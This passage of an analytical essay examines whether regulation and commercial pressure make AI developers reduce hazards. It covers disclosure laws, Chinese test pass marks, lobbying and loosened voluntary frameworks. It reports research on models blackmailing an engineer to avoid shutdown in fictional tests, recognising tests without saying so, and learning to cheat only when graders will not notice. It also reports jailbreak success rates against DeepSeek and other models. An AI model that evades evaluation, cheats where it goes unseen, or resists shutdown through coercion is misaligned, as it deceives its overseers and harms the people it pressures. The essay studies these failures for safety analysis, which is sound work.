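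Publication also gives critics specific promises to compare with a company's conduct. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI only because the company had published both its framework and its rating of the model. Under a voluntary system, the company that publishes most is the easiest to attack, as Papakonstantinou and colleagues pointed out. A law that makes its rivals publish too reduces that disadvantage.

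A legal minimum standard can keep developers from losing ground to rivals that spend less on safety. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote in its Preparedness Framework that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If a law required those safeguards of every developer, OpenAI would lose that reason for relaxing them, and the rival could not legally gain an advantage by omitting them. When Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, it similarly argued that without a common disclosure rule, competition could tempt developers to cut back their safety and transparency programmes.

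This is a good argument for minimum standards, but so far it applies only partly to the rules in force. SB 53 requires every large developer to publish a report, but it doesn't require any particular level of safety. Companies can therefore still gain by spending less on the safeguards they describe, though not by staying silent.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by a team led from Stanford University, does not show AI companies becoming more open overall. Developers' average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, partly because the index became more demanding and covered a different set of companies. The index also covers subjects well beyond safety, such as training data and energy use. A company can publish everything a safety law requires while becoming more secretive about these other subjects.

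### China's pass marks

Chinese regulators set their own requirements for what a model must be able to do. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in China have had to follow national rules, and most chatbots need a security assessment and official registration before launch. In early 2024 a government standards committee, TC260, published a document setting out what the assessment should cover. A national standard based on it took effect in November 2025.

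The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern "core socialist values", and include undermining state power and national unity as well as promoting terrorism and violence. Nine concern discrimination. Five concern commercial wrongs, such as infringing intellectual property, and seven concern harm to individuals, such as invading their privacy. The last two concern inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive services, such as medical advice. Developers have to build banks of test questions and meet these pass marks:

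| Type of question | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Questions covering all 31 risks** | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| **Questions the model should refuse** | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| **Questions the model should answer** | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

Without the requirement in the last row, a developer could pass the test by training its model to refuse anything that touched on politics. The questions a model must answer include some on China's political system, history and culture.

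A company can still do a lot to prepare for the test, since it builds its own question bank and may do the testing itself. Officials provide some check on this. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that staff of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, were putting their own questions to companies' models. Developers responded by removing problematic material from their training data and adding filters that block or replace forbidden answers. A model can pass with a filter even if it would give the forbidden answers without one.

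The pass marks suit some hazards much better than others. An offensive answer to one question in twenty is a nuisance that a chatbot's developer can reduce over time. But if someone wants help with a biological weapon, and each attempt has an independent 5 per cent chance of getting past the model's refusals, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is about 64 per cent. The 2024 document told developers to pay attention to longer-term dangers, including deception by AI and help with biological or chemical weapons, but it set no pass mark for them.

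In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, reported on several models from DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer. With a common jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's refusals, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested for comparison. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American ones.

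CAISI downloaded the models and ran them on its own computers, so its results don't reflect any filters on DeepSeek's own service. The downloaded model still showed its political training but had little resistance to a well-known jailbreak. This is roughly what one would expect if the developer had trained the model hard for the regulator's questions and much less for dangers that didn't affect its licence. It is a milder version of what Volkswagen did, and it may involve no deception.

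However, China's content rules probably didn't make DeepSeek's models any easier to misuse. CAISI is part of a government that sees DeepSeek as a strategic competitor, and it compared DeepSeek with some of the most carefully protected American models. In January 2025 the security company Cisco used an automated jailbreak to try 50 harmful requests on an earlier version of R1, and all 50 worked. The same attack succeeded 26 per cent of the time against OpenAI's o1-preview but 96 per cent of the time against Meta's Llama 3.1, which had never needed to pass a Chinese test. China's rules seem to have controlled what the models said about politics and left protection against dangerous misuse up to DeepSeek, much as it was up to Meta.

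## Do AI developers try to change the rules instead of their systems?

A company that dislikes a rule can change its product, or it can try to get the rule weakened or postponed. Suppose a planned rule would force an AI developer to add safeguards that cost $300 million a year, and a $50 million political campaign would have a one-in-four chance of delaying the rule by 16 months. The delay would save the developer $400 million, so the expected saving from the campaign is $100 million, twice its cost.

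If customers value the safeguards enough to bring the developer an extra $240 million a year, the rule costs it only $60 million a year. The expected saving from the campaign then falls to $20 million, which is less than the campaign costs. A developer therefore has the most reason to lobby against safeguards that protect people other than its customers, and these are also the safeguards the market is worst at supplying.

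Lobbying isn't always an attempt to avoid a safety duty. Developers know things about AI that legislators don't, some rules are badly drafted, and some developers lobby for stricter rules.

### Campaign money in the United States

In August 2025, Silicon Valley investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a super PAC. This is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Fortune (2025) reported that the group and its affiliates planned to spend $100 million supporting AI-friendly politicians of both parties, and would oppose those they saw as holding the industry back.

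By the end of March 2026, Leading the Future had raised $75.54 million, according to the election filings in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). More than 99 per cent of the money came from four people. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, had given $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, had given $12.5 million each. The filings list the Brockmans' gifts as personal, so the gifts don't show what OpenAI itself spends on politics, though Brockman has a stake in how governments treat the company.

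The whole network's funding is less clear. In April it said it had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Citation Needed, a project that tracks political spending, lists only $80.8 million raised, and $37.3 million spent on 239 efforts to influence elections. Part of the gap may be money given to an affiliate, Build American AI, which campaigns against stricter regulation and doesn't have to name its donors.

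Anthropic has funded supporters of strict AI rules. Early in 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a non-profit that campaigns for AI safety and has ties to three super PACs. One of these, Public First, raised about $3.4 million in the second quarter, much of it from Anthropic's executives and employees, including $1 million from Dario Amodei. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that Public First had about $494,000 left at the end of June, while Leading the Future, which opposes strict rules, had $31 million. These figures exaggerate the gap because Public First had just given $3.3 million to an affiliate, but the opponents of strict rules clearly had more to spend.

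All these sums are small for the industry. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI*, puts Anthropic's annualized revenue in February at $14 billion, so its $20 million gift equaled about half a day's revenue.

### State bills and attempts to override them

In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm and let the state sue any whose failures caused such harm. Anthropic asked for changes, then told the governor that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The governor vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed. That law mostly requires developers to publish and follow their own safety plans.

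Some companies would prefer the federal government to override state laws. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield developers from state rules if they cooperated voluntarily with federal agencies. The Trump administration and much of the industry supported a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which Dario Amodei publicly opposed. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the ban from a budget bill. Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but SB 53 still took effect.

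Developers fairly argue that following 50 different sets of state rules is expensive, and a single federal law could be just as strict. But the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws included no federal safety standard to replace them, so it would have saved companies money partly by leaving some hazards unregulated.

### Who wanted the European delay?

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. According to the law firm Cooley (2025), these duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI built into regulated products. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties were due, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

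Technology companies had asked for a delay. *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026), by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, compares the European Commission's proposals with the industry's written requests. The trade association DigitalEurope wanted the high-risk duties to wait until at least 12 months after the relevant technical standards were published. Another association, CCIA, wanted a similar delay for the whole Act, and Meta asked for a pause in both implementation and enforcement. The campaign groups put the digital industry's spending on EU lobbying at €151 million a year, up from €113 million in 2023, although that covers all digital issues, not just AI.

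It is less certain that this lobbying caused the delay. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the Commission had firmly ruled out delaying the Act, and that it changed its position after intense lobbying by businesses and perceived pressure from the Trump administration. According to Lewis Silkin (2025), the Commission itself attributed the delay to late technical standards. That is a real problem, because a company can't easily prove that it meets an unfinished standard. The Commission first proposed to start the duties once the standards were ready, much as the trade associations had asked, but it also set final dates in case the standards never came.

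Late standards explain only some of the Commission's proposals. Under the original Act, a company that decides its system isn't high-risk after all must still list it in a public database. The Commission proposed to drop this duty, as DigitalEurope and another industry association had requested. That doesn't prove the associations influenced the proposal, since officials may have agreed with them on the merits. The campaign groups themselves think insurers had more influence than technology companies on a separate proposal about automated decisions.

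The delay also helps general-purpose AI developers less than it may seem to, because it mainly concerns particular uses of AI, and the Act's duties for general-purpose models had already begun in August 2025. The same amendment also tightened the Act by introducing the ban on systems that undress people in photographs.

### Does Anthropic use fear to capture regulators?

In October 2025 Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, compared AI models to mysterious and sometimes scary creatures. David Sacks, an investor who was then the White House's AI and crypto czar, accused the company of regulatory capture, or getting rules written to suit itself. According to Kahn, Sacks claimed Anthropic was exaggerating the threat to win public support for rules it was better placed than anyone else to follow.

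Supporting a costly rule can be a good strategy for a large company. A rule that costs every developer $5 million a year takes 1 per cent of revenue from a developer that earns $500 million, but only 0.05 per cent from one that earns $10 billion. The larger company could support the rule purely to burden its smaller rivals.

Dario Amodei answered in a public statement that SB 53 exempts developers with annual revenue below $500 million. He added that Anthropic would gain nothing by harming start-ups, which are among its most important customers. He told Kahn that the company had "lots of friends in the Trump administration" and agreed with the administration on matters such as building more power plants for data centres.

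The exemption is a good answer to the charge about start-ups. SB 53 probably doesn't give Anthropic much of an advantage over its large rivals either, since OpenAI and Google had already published safety frameworks. Sacks would have a better case with export controls. Anthropic wants the US government to limit sales of AI chips to China, which would hold back Chinese competitors, some of which give away powerful coding models. But this position has also made Anthropic enemies in Washington, so it's a damaging strategy if the fear is fake. Anthropic can sincerely believe that AI is dangerous and still benefit from a rule, so asking whether the rule reduces a hazard is probably more useful than asking why Anthropic supports it.

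### Promises that companies can rewrite

A company needs nobody's permission to change a voluntary safety framework. OpenAI and Anthropic have both made important changes since the start of 2025.

| Change | Earlier promise | Later promise | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, April 2025: dangerous models** | Release nothing above "medium" risk | May release models with "High" capability if safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk | Stronger models need safeguards, and OpenAI has more experience |
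| **OpenAI, April 2025: rivals** | No general exception for rivals' behaviour | May adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Rivals' releases may change the overall risk |
| **Anthropic, May 2025: theft of models** | Protect against all but the most sophisticated insiders working for a state | No promise to stop sophisticated insiders, or any insider working for a state | The dangers of current models don't warrant it |
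| **Anthropic, February 2026: pausing** | Pause if safeguards fall behind | Delay in certain cases that depend on competitors | Competition, weak regulation and unclear test results |
| **Anthropic, July 2026: internal openness** | Show full risk reports to all staff with regular clearance | Show them to at least 200 employees | Some information is too sensitive as the company grows |

OpenAI's first change is smaller than it looks. The old framework measured the risk that remained after safeguards, while the new one rates what the model could do without them, so a model with "High" capability might also have passed under the old rules. OpenAI also removed manipulation and persuasion from the dangers it tests for under the framework. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would instead rely on its terms of service, restricting the use of its models in political campaigns and watching for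 violations.

The exception for rivals is a clearer concession to competition. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) attaches four conditions to it: before relaxing a requirement, OpenAI would confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall danger, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions would prevent a race to the very bottom if OpenAI followed them, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met them.

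Anthropic loosened its standard on insiders in the same month that it first applied the safeguards known as ASL-3, which are meant to stop people from stealing its models or using them to make chemical or biological weapons. The company argued that stopping a few skilled employees would do little to reduce these dangers, because an attacker is more likely to manipulate the public version of a model than to steal it. That may well be right, but people are likely to suspect a company's reasons when it loosens a standard just as the standard takes effect.

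### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

In its first framework, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures, according to PC Gamer. But a footnote let the company loosen its safeguards in an extreme emergency, Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI. The next version let it do so if a competitor was about to reach the same dangerous capability without equivalent protection.

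In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise. It now divides its framework into plans it will carry out whatever other developers do, such as keeping ASL-3 or better, and recommendations for the whole industry. The recommendations include security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model. Anthropic writes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

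Anthropic mainly argues that if a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful companies will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. It admits that this "has not yet arisen". Its announcement also gives other reasons (Anthropic, 2026). Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Governments had also moved slowly, and it thought the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company was blunter and cited "heightened competition".

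Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to think it was probably for the best. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause. Under the old rules, the company also had a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Anthropic now publishes regular reports on the overall risk from its models, including some that it uses only internally, and outsiders could learn more from these. But the company still sets its own goals and mostly judges its own progress, and Williams and Freund worry that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the reports.

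Some critics were much angrier. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises worthless. The change took away a reason to expect the company to stop if a future model proved too dangerous, though it did not remove any existing safeguard. The old promise had been valuable because it was supposed to hold even when keeping it became expensive.

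### OpenAI reaches its highest threshold

In August 2026, the time came for OpenAI to keep a promise of this kind. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a "Critical" level for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Under the framework, the company would "halt further development" of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

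On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused only the activities that did not yet meet stricter security controls, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). By 18 August the company was also rewriting the framework. Its explanation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, was that much of the document dated from 2023. OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after the first announcement, and its *Safety overview* confirms that the model had reached the Critical level.

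The framework did affect OpenAI's actions. The company limited Astra's strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It also trained the model to refuse more harmful requests and accepted that its new protections would sometimes interrupt customers' legitimate work. But OpenAI decided when the model had crossed the framework's threshold, which safeguards were good enough and when the halt could end. It could therefore technically keep its promise and still release the model within a month. It is very hard to tell from outside whether the release was that fast because the safeguards were ready or because rivals were close behind.

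In May, OpenAI (2026) followed Anthropic in publishing a separate document on how it meets its legal duties, so its more ambitious voluntary promises remain easier to change.

### Can only profit-maximisers stay at the frontier?

Some critics think companies were always going to weaken these promises. Only very large technology companies and investors can pay to build a leading model, and they expect a return. If a developer holds back a profitable model on principle, its backers can move their money and computing power to a rival that won't. They conclude that every developer still at the frontier will act to maximise profit, whatever its founders intended, and will drop its safety policies once they become expensive.

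The critics' favourite example is the attempt by OpenAI's non-profit board to remove Sam Altman. The board dismissed him in November 2023, Microsoft offered jobs to him and his staff, and he was back in charge within days. Amodei has described similar pressure, saying that if Anthropic sits on the sidelines, "we're just going to lose and stop existing as ...", as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports.

The critics expect companies to keep paying for technical safety research that makes models more reliable, because customers want reliable models. But they expect companies to resist anything that outsiders could use to stop them, so the critics would rather people paid attention to legislation than to company policies.

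This argument leads to a testable prediction, at least if "profit" means more than whatever a company chooses. Developers have accepted costs for safety, as when OpenAI paused training for two weeks and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, and when Anthropic delayed Mythos. Anthropic has also spent money to elect politicians who would regulate it, which counts against the claim that companies always resist outside control.

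A critic can reply that each of these decisions also protected the company's reputation or its standing with regulators, and so may have been profitable in the long run. No developer lost its place at the frontier as a result, and a two-week pause is about 4 per cent of a year. The argument would be seriously weakened only if a company fell behind for the sake of safety and stayed behind.

Anthropic's new framework suggests that the company doesn't plan to change the rules instead of its systems. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a model able to do the work of a top research team, it promises to delay until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained, but only for as long as the lead lasts. If all its competitors have strong safeguards, it promises to match them. In other cases it says it would "strongly consider" pausing, which is a much weaker commitment. Anthropic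 has therefore promised very little for a situation where it is level with careless rivals, which is when the critics expect commercial pressure to be greatest.

### Slowing down together

Companies afraid to slow down alone could agree to slow down together. Each would lose less, because its rivals would be waiting too. But antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, since customers then get less choice and may pay more.

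On 18 September 2026 a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. The subscribers will need to show that the companies made an agreement, because rivals can legally hold the same opinion. That may be harder to show because the companies kept releasing new models while their leaders called for caution.

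Even a weak lawsuit can make companies nervous about discussing safety with one another. Amodei had already asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow such talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Under a broad waiver, companies could use safety as an excuse to delay products or keep prices high. Most of the antitrust experts a business group consulted in November opposed a formal exemption but wanted regulators to explain what competitors may discuss.

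## Does training a system to reassure people make it less hazardous?

A developer might accept the existing rules and retrain its model until nobody finds it alarming. Byrnes's first objection to Gooen was that this may reveal very little about the model's aims. A really dangerous system would be clever enough to act harmless, just as people planning a coup keep quiet and stay obedient until they can do something irreversible.

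How much passing a safety test lowers the chance that a model is misaligned depends on how well a misaligned model would hide. Suppose a new model has a 10 per cent chance of being misaligned, and an aligned model passes the developer's safety tests 99 per cent of the time. If misaligned models hide poorly and pass only 20 per cent of the time, a pass lowers the chance of misalignment to about 2 per cent. If they behave well whenever they suspect a test, and so pass 95 per cent of the time, a pass lowers it only to 9.6 per cent.

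The objection doesn't apply to every misaligned model. A model has no reason to wait for an opportunity unless it has a goal it can achieve later. To wait undetected, it must also be able to tell when people are watching and control its behavior well enough not to reveal that goal.

Some models can already recognise a test without mentioning it. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, researchers examined it with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into plain English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report that the tool revealed cases where Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so, which anyone reading only its answers would have missed.

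But recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better in it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, describes a study of models that often engage in "metagaming", roughly, reasoning about how a test works. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what you would expect if they were hiding bad intentions. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use. This is good news about current models, though Byrnes was talking about more powerful ones.

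### Reliable workers and reliable conspirators

Gooen claimed that reliable services solve much of the alignment problem. Byrnes also replied to this, saying that coup plotters are less dangerous if they have dementia, and that you can check for dementia before any coup by watching how competent, cooperative and productive they are. An excellent work record therefore shows that a system would be a capable conspirator, but not whether it is conspiring.

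Byrnes's argument assumes that competence and good aims are separable, so that training can produce a very capable system with the wrong aims. It also assumes that somebody will build systems that can plot. Gooen could reject the second assumption, since companies might get most of what they want from agents made of narrow parts with little access to anything important. Few companies would then have a reason to build the kind of system Byrnes fears.

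If companies do build such systems, Gooen needs a different premise, that making a system reliable also improves its aims. This is more plausible for some sorts of reliability than for others. One agent may never lose a customer's files because it understands the filing system perfectly, and another because it asks before deleting anything. Only the second has learned to respect limits on its authority, which would also matter in a much more powerful system. Business customers want both competence and respect for limits, but a developer can improve an agent's competence without changing how well it respects limits.

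### Four ways that good behaviour can mislead

In *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky tells a story that begins with customer service chatbots that give false information, insult people or refuse to answer valid questions. Companies train these faults away, and some observers celebrate that "the market takes care of it". Karnofsky thinks such training could produce a superficial improvement while the big risks remain, and he gives four reasons why it is hard to measure whether an AI system is safe.

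He calls one the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who seemed unusually clean while running a sophisticated operation to hide his drug use. The problem, which Byrnes also raises, is that it is hard to tell whether a clever agent is behaving well or only appearing to.

The King Lear problem is that an AI may behave well while people are in control and differently once it could take control itself. Before he abdicated, Lear had to decide how much power to give each daughter, having seen only how they treated him as king. Nobody can test this cleanly, because a fully realistic test would mean handing over real power. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) starts from a similar difficulty. Developers can train a model to follow instructions in situations where disobedience would do no harm, but they need it to stay obedient where going rogue could succeed.

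Karnofsky's other two problems concern systems that don't exist yet. The lab mice problem is that studying today's AI to learn about tomorrow's may be like testing human medicines only on mice. When he wrote, AI systems weren't advanced enough to show the behaviour that researchers most wanted to study, such as deceiving people. That is much less true after the break-ins and deceptive agents of 2026, so researchers now have better examples to study. The first contact problem is that AI may one day be far more capable than any human, and planning for that is like planning to meet extraterrestrials.

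Because of these problems, someone can be pleased with today's models and still expect trouble from future ones. In November 2025, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) that most current language models were "pretty well aligned" but that he was still very worried about future ones. OpenAI likewise warns that evidence that justifies confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

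### How penalties could teach concealment

Later in Karnofsky's story, more capable AIs fake research data and steal money. Companies again penalise the bad behaviour, and the incidents become rarer. But the AIs have learned to avoid stealing only when people are likely to find out.

Training could teach a model to cheat only when nobody will notice, even if no one intends it. Suppose a model could cheat on 1,000 training tasks, and graders would notice on 900 of them. Honest work earns 6 points per task, unnoticed cheating earns 10, and caught cheating loses 10. A model that always cheats scores −8,000, one that never cheats scores 6,000, and one that cheats only when nobody will notice scores 6,400. The penalties eliminate obvious cheating but leave careful cheating slightly ahead of honest work. If graders would miss cheating on only 10 of the 1,000 tasks, that lead would shrink from 400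 points to 40.

Training may still produce the honest model. It adjusts the model a little at a time rather than comparing every possible strategy and picking the best, and "never cheat" may well be easier to learn than "cheat when the grader can't tell". Karnofsky offers his story as a way to picture the danger, without claiming to settle the question, and says its details are very unlikely to match the future.

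A character in the story points to a chart on which incidents become rarer as the AIs become more powerful, and a colleague replies that the AIs may just be getting better at avoiding detection. Anthropic now has fairly similar figures. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report from 5 December 2026, the company's automated misalignment score falls from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for the larger Claude Fable 5.2. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, cautioned that the models' growing awareness of tests makes the results harder to interpret.

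### When a safety score measures ability

Safety scores can also rise as models become more powerful because many safety tests partly measure general ability. To check how common this was, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, combined the results of 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single ability score for each of 26 chat models. They weighted the tests to capture as much of the variation between models as possible, and the score accounted for about 71 per cent of it. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety test matched their ranking for ability.

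A correlation of 100 per cent means the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tended to do worse on safety.

| Safety test | What a good score means | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| **QuALITY** | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 88.8% |
| **ETHICS** | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| **TruthfulQA** | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
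| **MT-Bench** | Gives answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| **Discrim-Eval** | Treats different groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| **MACHIAVELLI** | Avoids causing harm and seeking power in text games | −49.9% |
| **Sycophancy** | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

The ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another, so the top four safety tests in the table behaved like additional ability tests. A developer could raise its scores on them by training a larger model, then advertise the higher scores as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing, whether or not the developer means to mislead. For example, they criticise Google DeepMind for reporting one set of questions as a safety measure when its creators had included it only for comparison.

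These figures fit Byrnes's side of the argument about reliability quite well. A model that does well on ETHICS can identify what people consider right, but so could a competent conspirator. The MACHIAVELLI and sycophancy tests measure how models tend to behave, and the more capable models did worse on them. MT-Bench is perhaps the most relevant to the market, since it scores answers higher when people prefer them. A company that uses such scores to measure alignment may mostly be measuring how useful its product is.

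Still, a safety gain that comes from greater ability can be real. Ren and colleagues accept that a model that makes fewer factual mistakes will give fewer people dangerous advice by accident, although a malicious user may do more damage with the same model. A low correlation with ability also doesn't make a test a good measure of safety. The study is now dated, as it covered models such as Llama 3, and developers have since built many tests of how agents behave.

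### Two ways to stop a model blackmailing people

Experiments at Anthropic have shown that retraining can correct a single behaviour or change a model's general disposition. In 2025 the company reported that models from across the industry, including its own Claude 4 models, sometimes did harmful things in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to a gap in Claude's safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. When the model acted as an agent with tools in a dramatic scenario, it seems to have fallen back on what it had learned from general text, including science fiction about badly behaved AIs. Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a different name, which is one sign of this.

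The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 invented scenarios that closely resembled the tests and in which the AI always declined to do wrong. Across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing somebody for a crime), this lowered the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When they used examples in which the AI behaved just as well but also thought through its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. With nearly three times as much of this training text, it fell to about 1 per cent.

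Kutasov and colleagues found that training a model on scenarios like those in their misalignment tests nearly eliminated misalignment on the tests but did not reduce it in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of behaviour. They consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model it released, this way. The model almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than later Claude models in situations unlike its training. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that when Sonnet 4.5's measured misalignment unexpectedly dropped to zero, researchers asked whether the model was simply aware that it was being tested. Its training on similar scenarios may also partly explain the drop.

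The better fix used training material very unlike the tests. The researchers wrote conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and asked Claude for advice, so Claude itself had no tools and faced no temptation. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations (a token is a word or part of one) improved results on the original tests as much as training on 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. It also produced the best overall result in the audit.

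The rate of misbehaviour depended heavily on the quality of the advice. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic explains how Claude should act and why. When the researchers skipped the rewriting, the rate went back up to 19 per cent.

In another experiment, training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut its rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. The stories weren't specifically about blackmail, and many described only a difficult conversation with a user. In a related experiment, the benefits of training on the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning.

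A model that refuses to blackmail people may have learned a broad principle or only how to respond to one kind of scenario. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained each of two models on documents describing a different set of intended values, then gave both identical alignment training. The models still adopted different values.

All these results have limits. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and they say their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. They also can't rule out dangerous situations that their audits didn't try. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) wrote on behalf of another Anthropic team, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.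 The two accounts are compatible because some training carries over to new situations much better than the rest. A developer has to test a model in unfamiliar situations to find out which kind of training it has used.

### Can one good habit improve the others?

There is good evidence from OpenAI that training a model on wrong answers in one area, such as insecure computer code, can make it misbehave in many others. Its researchers found a pattern of internal activity that grew stronger as this happened, and they could make the model behave better or worse by weakening or strengthening the pattern.

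Other OpenAI researchers asked whether good behaviour spreads in the same way. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues trained two models with equal computing power. One received only standard reinforcement learning. For the other, they replaced 5 per cent of that training with realistic conversations in which the model was rewarded for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. The second model did better on 44 of 53 tests that were not part of this training and significantly worse on three, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53.

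The two models used the same computing power, so a difference in compute can't explain the gain. That partly answers the worry about safetywashing. Scores also improved on MACHIAVELLI, where more capable models had done worse in 2024.

In a stricter experiment, Jagadeesh and colleagues used extra conversations only about health. The resulting model improved on 17 tests unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of cheating on coding tasks. This is strong evidence for Gooen's view, since it suggests that a company that makes its medical chatbot more honest might get a more honest coding agent as well. However, the researchers rewarded honesty and caution directly. A company that rewarded whatever patients rated highly might instead get models that flatter users on other tasks too.

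The same paper also gives a reason to doubt that models have a single good or bad character. The researchers compared scores on many alignment tests across OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-5.5 and found an average correlation between tests of only 0.107. That is more than chance would produce, so the tests have something in common. But how two models compare on a test of sycophancy, for example, is a poor guide to which will scheme less.

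Even a group that expects the worst from advanced AI describes something similar. If Anyone Builds It's *Doesn’t the Claude chatbot show signs of being aligned?* guesses that training changes a model's apparent preferences while deeper drives persist. Yet it also suggests that the models of mid-2025 were less like schemers with a plan than like a tangle of mechanisms that respond to context, and calls the situation "messy and ambiguous". If so, a model that behaves well may have neither hidden malice nor a general goodness that a developer could strengthen. Fixing one fault would then fix a few similar ones but leave the rest.

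Training against a specific fault can work beyond the tests used to develop it. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes how AI agents devised training methods against ten faults, such as deception and sycophancy, by trying to improve scores on several public tests at once. The best methods also worked on a test that the agents hadn't used, in longer audits and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is more encouraging than the failure of Anthropic's blackmail scenarios, perhaps because the agents had to satisfy several different tests. But the researchers chose these faults because public tests could already measure them, so the study leaves open what happens to faults that nobody has measured.

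### When does a commercial repair reach the hazard?

Even when a visible fault and a hidden hazard share a cause, fixing the fault reduces the hazard only if the developer addresses that cause. Suppose programmers complain that a coding agent fakes its test results, and the developer discovers that it had been rewarding the agent for passing tests by any means. If the developer changes those rewards, the agent may also become less willing to break into a computer to finish a task. But if the developer only penalises the faked results that programmers notice, the agent may learn to fake results in ways that are harder to detect.

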